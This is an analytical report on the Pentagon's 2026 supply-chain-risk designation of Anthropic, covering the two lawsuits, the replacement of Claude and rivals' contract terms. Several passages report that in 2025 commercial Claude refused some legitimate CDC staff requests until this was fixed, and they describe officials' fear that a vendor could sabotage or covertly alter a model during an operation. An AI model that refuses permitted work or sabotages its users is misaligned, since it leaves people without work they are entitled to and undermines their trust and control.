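Anthropic sued the government twice on 9 March 2026, ten days after Trump and Hegseth announced the company's punishment. It won relief in San Francisco in 17 days but had won none in Washington by early December. It needed both suits because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Under the 2018 act, according to Lawfare, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could bring its other claims before a trial judge.

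### What a company has to prove

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have, and not just could have, done the same thing if the company had said nothing.

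An AI company that refuses a government contract term has usually also explained why. The government, as a customer, may hold the refusal against the company, but the explanation is speech. This complicates the company's case, because a court has to decide whether officials were reacting to the refusal or the explanation.

Government contractors also have weaker speech rights than the public in some situations. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish hauler said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but it told judges to weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its services well, as they do when a public employee sues. The Court did not decide whether this protection covers companies bidding for new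 work. The federal appeals court for California and other western states has extended it to them, but a company that has never sold to the government may find it harder to win such a case elsewhere.

Officials may also pressure a company through its customers or suppliers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers to drop it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private businesses into punishing someone's speech. That ruling would cover a threat to Amazon over its dealings with Anthropic, if the motive was Anthropic's speech. Anthropic would have to prove that the threat was made, possibly in a phone call it wasn't on. The NRA sued in 2018 and waited six years for the Supreme Court's ruling, and an appeals court then decided that the regulator didn't have to pay damages.

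A due process claim concerns how the government reached its decision. No company has a right to a federal contract, but courts protect the right to be considered for one, especially when officials also damage the company's reputation. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus". The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and stop shops from selling them alcohol. When such an interest is at stake, officials must normally tell the company what they plan to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before they act. They can act first if the matter is truly urgent, for instance because a suspected terrorist group might move its money.

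Finally, the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges review an agency's reasoning. A judge can set aside a decision that goes beyond the agency's legal powers, skips a required step or is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. Judges can also reject a made-up reason, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census. These claims are easier to win than a retaliation claim because they don't require proof of a grudge. But judges defer heavily to officials, particularly on national security.

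### The California case

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under Section 3252. Her preliminary injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February while the case continued. It didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch suppliers by lawful means.

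The administration complied with the injunction by removing the labels from Anthropic and taking other steps so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Government lawyers appealed on 2 April but never asked for an emergency order to lift the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

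Lin heard final arguments on 30 July, in a hearing that Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. She asked whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, cancelled the designation and made the injunction permanent. The government asked for seven days before the new injunction took effect. She refused because the government had followed the earlier one for five months and couldn't name any harm from doing so.

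The government's best argument on speech was that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years before the dispute reached the press, and both Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum attacked the company's public statements. In Lin's view, Michael was quietly negotiating a deal while his superiors made a public example of the company.

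This is persuasive about the tone of the punishment, but less so about its cause. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term and made it two days before Amodei's public refusal. Amodei had already been speaking about the issue for weeks, so his speech may still have provoked the threat. But a judge could reasonably conclude, as two judges in Washington did, that Hegseth was angry about the contract terms.

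The government also argued that Lin should use the more forgiving *Umbehr* test. She replied that the test applies when officials act as a customer, by ending a contract or declining to award one, and that a boycott by every military contractor goes far beyond that. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Umbehr* too. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its contract, a judge would have used *Umbehr*, and the government would have had a better chance of winning.

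Officials can also make retaliation harder to prove by keeping hostile language out of their orders. Earlier in 2026, the appeals court above Lin considered a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions against one of Trump's executive orders. The court found that hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points weren't enough to prove retaliation, because the order itself was based on national security and contained no hostile language. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case because the insults were in the orders themselves.

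Lin found that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, and learned the reasons for the designation only through its lawsuit. Talking to Anthropic earlier might have prevented a serious mistake, since Michael's main fear was that the company would disable Claude during an operation. Lin relied heavily on past rulings by the Washington appeals court. One of them, issued nine days before hers, held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, respond before labelling it a Chinese military company.

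Lin also held that the designation didn't fit Section 3252 and that the Pentagon's reasons looked like a pretext, partly because officials wrote them after Hegseth announced the result and changed them during the lawsuit.

Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had no power under the Constitution or any statute to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin said the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded his authority. The loss made no practical difference, because she found other grounds for blocking the agencies from carrying out the order. Losing such a claim would matter more if the government used a power that Congress has protected from most other claims.

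### The Washington case

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

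Under that reasoning, the better a company can absorb a loss, the easier it is for a judge to let the loss continue, so companies can't rely on their wealth to protect them. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the same principles affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

The judges also hinted at the eventual outcome in their order. They called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they sped up the case and heard arguments on 19 May.

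At that hearing Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But both descriptions fit every frontier model, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Henderson saw no evidence of malice. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

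The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, more than four months after the hearing. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning in detail.

The majority began with the broad reading of "manipulate". Anthropic had argued that it can't switch off an installed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use AI "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of looking for a less intrusive measure, which would have meant examining every use of Claude by every contractor.

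The majority treated one piece of evidence very differently than Lin did. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might cut off its software. The majority included this among the Pentagon's reasons and found ample support for the department's conclusion. Lin noted that Anthropic hadn't tried to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

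The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety. But they found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its campaigning.

The majority's ruling on notice may be the most useful part of the decision for future officials. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed the exclusion. Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had now made its case and lost. It also held that the need to move quickly justified hearing from the company after excluding it. An agency can therefore exclude a company before hearing from it, then use its own refusal to reconsider as proof that listening earlier wouldn't have helped.

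Henderson dissented, pointing out that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage." She argued that it means deceptive, subversive acts, which would exclude Anthropic's openly stated limits. (The Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly states that she thought Anthropic met the definition.) She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

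In its rehearing petition of 13 October, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also objects that Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence, and that it received less protection than the court has given to alleged foreign terrorist organisations.

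The comparison with terrorist groups is strong because the court's own precedents require advance notice unless officials show a specific need to skip it. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

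Morse predicted that the court would agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. No decision had become public by early December.

Winning the rehearing might not end Anthropic's exclusion quickly. When the court found that the government had failed to give proper notice to Hesai and to two Iranian opposition groups, it sent the cases back to officials without cancelling the labels. If it rules for Anthropic only on notice, the exclusion could stay in force while the Pentagon repeats the procedure. Anthropic probably has to win its argument about the meaning of the law or its free-speech argument to end the exclusion.

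### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws, and the 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower definition. Neither court's decisions bind the other, so both results can stand until a higher court rules.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and both rested largely on Michael's memorandum. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for one designation, while the Washington majority found that it hadn't caused the other. Part of the difference may be procedural. Lin could consider sworn statements from Anthropic's executives, whereas an appeals court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the agency's record. The two courts also disagree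 about how much a judge should trust the government's account of its motives.

Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and Pentagon contractors can use Claude in work they do for other customers. The exclusion under the 2018 act still covers the Pentagon's own purchases and contractors' work for it.

Contractors may go further than the exclusion requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stopped would be doing much of what Hegseth's order demanded, even though Lin had blocked the order.

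Anthropic lost its challenge to the broader of the two designations, but its California victory probably matters more because it removed the order that threatened the company's private sales and its suppliers.

Together, the rulings give a company a reason to explain its refusal publicly. Lin said that private statements about the two limits were also protected speech, but her evidence of retaliation came mostly from officials' anger about publicity. A company that refuses silently gives officials less to be angry about, but it also leaves a judge with less reason to think they were punishing speech. If the Washington ruling stands, officials can lawfully exclude that company from Pentagon work just for refusing an essential term.

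### How long each restriction lasted

The table shows how many days passed from the start of each measure to the first relief. It also includes the June export order and the first halt to the Revolution Wind project for comparison with Anthropic's experience.

| Measure | Began | First relief | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban on federal use | 27 February 2026 | Lin's injunction, 26 March | 27 |
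| Hegseth's order to contractors | 27 February 2026 | Lin's injunction, 26 March | 27 |
| Designation under Section 3252 | 3 March 2026 | Lin's injunction, 26 March | 23 |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act | 3 March 2026 | None by 5 December | 277 |
| Export order on Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Commerce withdrew it, 30 June | 18 |
| First halt to Revolution Wind | 22 August 2025 | Court order, 22 September | 31 |

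Ten of the 27 days passed before Anthropic sued, so the court took 17 days to rule. That is quick for a dispute this complicated, though a judge can move faster. Trump issued an executive order against the law firm Perkins Coie in March 2025, and a judge blocked most of it within six days. Courts tend to hurry when the harm is immediate and obvious. If Anthropic's cloud suppliers had begun to cut it off in the first week of March, it could have asked for a temporary restraining order and might well have received one within days.

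The relief also came before much of the harm was done. The government was phasing out its business with Anthropic over six months, so much of that business remained when Lin intervened. The order to contractors took effect at once, but many were still working out what to do. Lin could have prevented far less if the punishment had done all its damage in the first week.

Even if a company wins in court, it generally can't recover what it lost while waiting for a ruling. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't allow damages, and the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue federal officials personally for First Amendment retaliation. If the government breaks a contract, the company can claim money for that in a separate court, but the claim wouldn't cover business lost from private customers who left because of the label.

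The 277 days are probably a better guide to what a careful government could achieve. Anthropic always had a judge in Washington to hear its case, and the court gave the case priority. The exclusion lasted because the judges would not suspend a national-security decision before ruling on it, and then upheld it. If the full court reverses their ruling in 2027, the Pentagon will have kept Claude out of its contractors' work for about a year under a decision that was unlawful from the start.

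### Which powers a judge can review

Both of Anthropic's suits concerned procurement, where judges have relatively wide powers. A company punished in another way might have fewer arguments.

| Power | How a company gets to court | What the judge can examine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under Section 3252 | Suit before a trial judge | Speech, due process, legal authority, procedure and reasoning | Officials may be able to block review by limiting disclosure |
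| Exclusion under the 2018 act | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice | The same | A broad statute and great deference to the agency |
| Export licence | Suit before a trial judge | Mainly constitutional claims and claims that Commerce exceeded its powers | Congress ruled out ordinary review of agency reasoning |
| Construction permit | Usually a suit before a trial judge | Speech, due process, legal authority, procedure and reasoning | Officials can delay without issuing a decision |
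| Antitrust investigation | Usually a challenge to a demand for documents, or a defense once the agency sues | Whether the demand is proper, or the merits of the agency's case | Opening an investigation isn't a final decision |

When the defense secretary keeps the reasons for a Section 3252 exclusion secret, a clause in the law rules out bid protests and review "in any Federal court." According to Lawfare, Anthropic would have had several ways around this clause, such as arguing that it protects only the decision to keep information secret, not the exclusion itself. The question didn't come up because the government published its whole record. A defense secretary who wanted to avoid another loss could classify the reasons next time and argue that no judge may look at them. This might fail, because courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, but the company could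 spend months arguing about whether it was allowed to sue.

Export controls give officials more protection from judicial review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most licensing decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let a judge ask whether an agency's reasons make sense. A company could still claim retaliation or argue that Commerce had no power to act at all, but either would be difficult. To show retaliation, the company would need evidence of motive, which it is unlikely to find in an is-informed letter. The argument about Commerce's power resembles the only claim Anthropic lost outright in California, although the limits in export law are more specific than the ones Anthropic relied on there. Lin's finding that the Pentagon's explanation didn't match its own evidence might therefore have been little help against the June order, on which no judge ever ruled.

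Permits are at the other extreme. If officials deny or suspend a permit, the company can bring all the ordinary claims, as the wind developers did when they won five orders in a few weeks. But if officials don't act on an application, a judge has no decision to review. The company can ask a court to find the delay unreasonable, but judges usually give the agency considerable time before they agree.

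A company usually can't sue to end an antitrust investigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Standard Oil of California couldn't challenge the FTC's decision to open proceedings against it until those proceedings were over, however expensive they were to defend. A company can contest a demand for documents, and a claim of retaliation sometimes succeeds. In August 2025 a judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding that the agency had probably sent it to punish the group's reporting on Elon Musk's social network, X. Media Matters could cite public statements by officials who disliked its work. By the time of the ruling, the group had been under the demand for almost three months and had told the court that it had avoided some stories for fear of further trouble.

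## Whether the government can do without the company

When Hegseth acted against Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon had no replacement ready for much of its classified work.

### Six more months of Claude

Hegseth announced in a single post that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. War with Iran began the next day. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to plan strikes, reportedly still ran on Claude. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that a new contract was close.

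Michael said he feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, yet the Pentagon left Claude in place during a war. Officials must have thought sabotage unlikely, or thought that losing Claude immediately would be worse. The delay doesn't prove that they privately trusted the company, because they may have kept using Claude only until another supplier could replace it.

### The government's interest in Mythos

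The government wanted more from Anthropic after the company announced Mythos on 7 April. Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 17 April, Amodei discussed the model with Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos, and one of them said other parts of the Pentagon were too. The Pentagon was therefore expanding its use of Anthropic's technology while its lawyers argued in court that the technology endangered national security. By June, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive cyber operations (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*).

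The NSA also needed Anthropic because of a chip shortage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarises a New York Times report, intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos runs on older chips. Wiles personally approved a contract that left out the "any lawful use" language and barred the model from processing Americans' data. The White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

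If that report is right, officials gave Anthropic much of what Hegseth had punished it for requesting, at least on surveillance. They made this concession where they had no good substitute for the company's model. Anthropic's advantage may not last. The White House approved $9 billion for new chips, though Congress still had to agree, and with enough of them the NSA could run a competitor's model.

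Other agencies found it harder to get Mythos. The Commerce Department's AI testing center was reportedly trying it in April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had no access, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the White House was working to give agencies access, but a budget office spokesperson then said the office wasn't planning any policy change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Later that month, White House staff were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain-risk designation, according to a third Axios *Scoop* (2026).

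In June, technology chiefs at several agencies were still frustrated. One source in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) complained that they were "arbitrarily blocked" from using Mythos while private companies used it. Another source thought Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to check each flaw it found and decide how to fix it. These agencies wanted Mythos but could evidently keep operating without it.

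The export order of 12 June then disrupted the government's own work by taking Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find security flaws and protect classified networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. An American official reportedly said that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access altogether. Senator Mark Warner had said that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, but the official said Warner had misunderstood an authorised test.

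### Who uses Anthropic's models now

Judge Lin's rulings allow civilian agencies to use Claude. After her March injunction, GSA restored Anthropic's models to the status they had before Trump's ban and said it would offer them in its own chat tool. In the summer, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals that were about to expire. That figure combines all three products, so it doesn't show how many employees used Claude. NASA was reportedly deploying Mythos in April, although it had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's post.

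The Pentagon remains the main exception, because the appeals court upheld its exclusion of Anthropic in September. Officials disagreed publicly about the company that month. Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and a day later Michael replied that it was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### The Defense Production Act

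Hegseth threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't accept his terms. Using it would have meant compelling the company rather than using leverage over it.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before its other work. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. The Pentagon routinely uses the act to have its orders filled first. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models.

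It is unclear whether the act could have made Anthropic drop its limits, and the answer probably depends on what exactly the government ordered.

Officials might have ordered Anthropic to supply the existing Claude Gov model under a contract without the two restrictions. The government could argue that Anthropic was capable of performing it because it was already supplying the model. But the act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". They also forbid suppliers to give these priority orders worse terms than other comparable orders. Anthropic could say that its limits were established terms, and that it already gave the military more freedom than its commercial customers. The government could answer that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, not what the buyer does with the product. No court has settled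 this for AI models, and the Commerce Department could try to rewrite the regulations.

An order to train a different model would be harder to defend. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards outside the contract: Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, and separate systems can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor can't intervene, but the model's training still affects what it will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of its staff's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. Cancelling a contract clause wouldn't remove refusals that come from training. To remove them, officials would have to order Anthropic to make a product it doesn't sell, and the regulations let a supplier reject such orders. The company could also argue that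 the government was forcing it to express values it rejects.

The threat also fit badly with calling Anthropic a danger. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, invoking the act would have meant that the company was essential to national security. The Pentagon could argue that Claude was valuable and only the contract terms were dangerous, so an order removing the terms would remove the danger. But that argument doesn't reconcile the threat with Michael's other fear, that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a model, because nobody who seriously suspected a supplier of sabotage would force it to keep supplying the military.

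Hegseth never carried out the threat. He had less need to once OpenAI signed, and an order would have invited another lawsuit over an untested use of the law.

### How hard it was to replace Claude

By September the Pentagon had a strong case that it could manage without Anthropic. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports Michael's claim that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster.

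A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as substitutes, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had helped start the dispute, and Sankar credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to switch between models. The March removal order gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, and about a tenth of the classified work missed that deadline. But the military moved most of that work in about six months, during which it also fought a war.

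To replace a model, staff have to rewrite instructions that worked with the old one, test whether the new one makes different mistakes, and get it approved for secure networks. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into a common format before other software uses it, and planning how the system will run if no suitable model is available. Palantir's customers could already choose among models, which presumably made switching easier. An office that had built its own tools around Claude would have had more work to do.

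The switch may also have slowed users' work in ways that Michael's figures don't measure. One official told Vincent that Claude, at home, could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the official mainly blamed the Pentagon's platform, which wouldn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Adding Claude to the same platform wouldn't have fixed either problem.

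Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leading model can change every month.

### The terms rivals accepted

Anthropic's rivals let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes, but some still got limits into their contracts.

OpenAI said its February agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. The company also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and have security-cleared staff involved. But the contract wording it published restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed, so officials couldn't loosen them later. If so, the clause protects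 against future changes but adds little to the existing rules.

After the backlash, OpenAI announced stronger surveillance terms that barred deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Talks with Anthropic had reportedly broken down over the use of such data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, couldn't use its services without a further agreement. The word "deliberate" leaves officials some room, since an analyst might collect Americans' data while looking for something else. But if the Pentagon could accept these terms from OpenAI, Anthropic's demand on surveillance can't have been wholly unworkable.

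Google reached an agreement for classified work in April. It reportedly allows any lawful government purpose, while stating that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations, so these limits are closer to a shared expectation than to a condition it can enforce. xAI agreed to all lawful uses in February and isn't known to have asked for any exceptions.

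Open-weight models such as Nemotron give the government more independence than any of these contracts does. Once the Pentagon has a copy of the weights, it can run the model on its own computers, and the developer can't withdraw it. The developer could still refuse to supply the next version.

### A two-company example

A company's refusal stops the government from using AI in a certain way only if other capable suppliers refuse too. But each of them can gain by accepting, as a simple example shows.

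Suppose two companies make equally good models, and the government wants one for mass surveillance. If only one company accepts, it gets a contract worth 10, and the government punishes the other, which loses 3. If both accept, they split the business and get 5 each. If both refuse, neither gets any money, but the public is protected, which each company values as much as a contract worth 8.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
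|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A loses 3, B gets 10 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 10, B loses 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by accepting whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 10 instead of 8, and if B accepts, A gets 5 instead of losing 3. B faces the same choice, so both accept and get 5, although each would have gotten 8 if both had refused.

Now suppose the companies value preventing surveillance more, at 12. A would then rather refuse if it knew B would, but not alone. A should refuse only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that B will too. If the government raises the punishment for refusing alone from 3 to 13, A needs to be 90% sure. Punishing one company harshly can therefore discourage others that sincerely want to refuse.

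More suppliers make it harder for company A to count on a unanimous refusal. If A has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can supply the government, A has to be about 95% sure that each will refuse to be 80% sure that all four will. An open-weight model that's good enough for the job would make even a unanimous refusal useless.

The example leaves out reasons a company might refuse alone. It may keep staff and customers who admire its decision, or it may not want to take part in something it considers wrong. If these reasons matter enough to the company, refusing is the better choice whatever its rivals do. Real models also differ, so Anthropic's refusal could delay a use that only Claude did well. The NSA's shortage of new chips also gave Anthropic bargaining power that a supplier with an interchangeable model wouldn't have had.

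### What rivals' employees said

Before Hegseth's deadline, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which eventually had hundreds of signatures. They argued that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses Anthropic had refused.

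The letter was a sensible approach, since a company has less reason to accept if it trusts its rivals to refuse. It also probably carried less antitrust risk than an agreement among the companies. But employees can't commit their employers, so the letter could give a company only limited confidence that its rivals would refuse.

In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that the designation would hurt American competitiveness and discourage open debate about AI's risks, and that the Pentagon could instead have cancelled the contract and bought from another company. Their support was limited, because someone can oppose the punishment and still think their own employer should take the business.

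Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics, resigned over OpenAI's agreement, saying the company had announced it without settling the necessary safeguards. In April hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work, but Google signed its agreement.

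## What refusal has cost and what compliance has brought

When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the courts that the punishment could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Work for the Pentagon accounted for only hundreds of millions of dollars. Rao expected most of the loss to come from customers who interpreted the government's orders as broadly as possible.

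Anthropic also told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. The forecast assumed that every measure stayed in force and that the company could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors.

Amodei had sounded much calmer a few days before the lawsuit. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered only their use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Both statements could be true, since Amodei was describing the designation's legal scope and Rao was predicting how frightened customers would behave. But neither estimate was neutral, because Amodei also wanted to keep customers from leaving and Rao wanted a judge to act quickly.

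Anthropic had already suffered some damage by the time Lin intervened on 26 March. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The supply-chain findings didn't apply to that civilian agency, so the partner was presumably reacting to Trump's ban. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

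A hundred worried customers is a small number for a company of Anthropic's size. It had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year by the end of October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). But it had fewer in March, and the customers who got in touch may have included some of the largest.

### Growth since the designation

In February, Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News. Investors valued the company at $380 billion around the time of the designation, according to Kalkine, up from $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). By 31 October, sales were running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That is nearly six times the February figure, and $10 billion of the increase came in October.

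Investors also kept backing Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion while it was still fighting both designations. Its November share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened 34% higher on the first day of trading, briefly putting the company above $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

The third quarter was weaker. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports final revenue of $17.0 billion, slightly above the earlier estimate, but an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo attributes the loss to about $5 billion of spending on short-term computing capacity. Revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, though that was slow for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled because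 customers disliked several of its new models and OpenAI's were better than expected. This evidence doesn't suggest that the government was the main cause.

### Why growth doesn't show the designation was harmless

Anthropic forecast what would happen if the whole punishment stood, but Lin's injunction suspended most of it within a month. The growth since then is weak evidence of what the order to contractors would have done if it had lasted a year.

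Anthropic may also have grown more slowly because of the dispute. This is hard to test, because no undesignated company sold the same products. Losing $3 billion in revenue would have meant losing a sixth of the $18 billion the company projected for 2026 before the dispute, but actual revenue was far higher. If sales stay at October's rate for the rest of the year, the last three quarters alone will bring in about $49 billion, and a $3 billion shortfall would be easy to overlook.

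A shortage of computing capacity probably hid some of the damage too. Particle News reported in June that demand was straining Anthropic's supply of compute, and the company was still renting extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter. During a shortage, a company can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else and lose little revenue. That would no longer be true if supply caught up with demand.

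The narrower forecast, about Pentagon-related revenue, looks more accurate. Fortune reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. By the autumn it had also moved nearly all of its classified work. Anthropic hasn't published how much contractors cut their use of Claude in Pentagon work, which the surviving exclusion covers.

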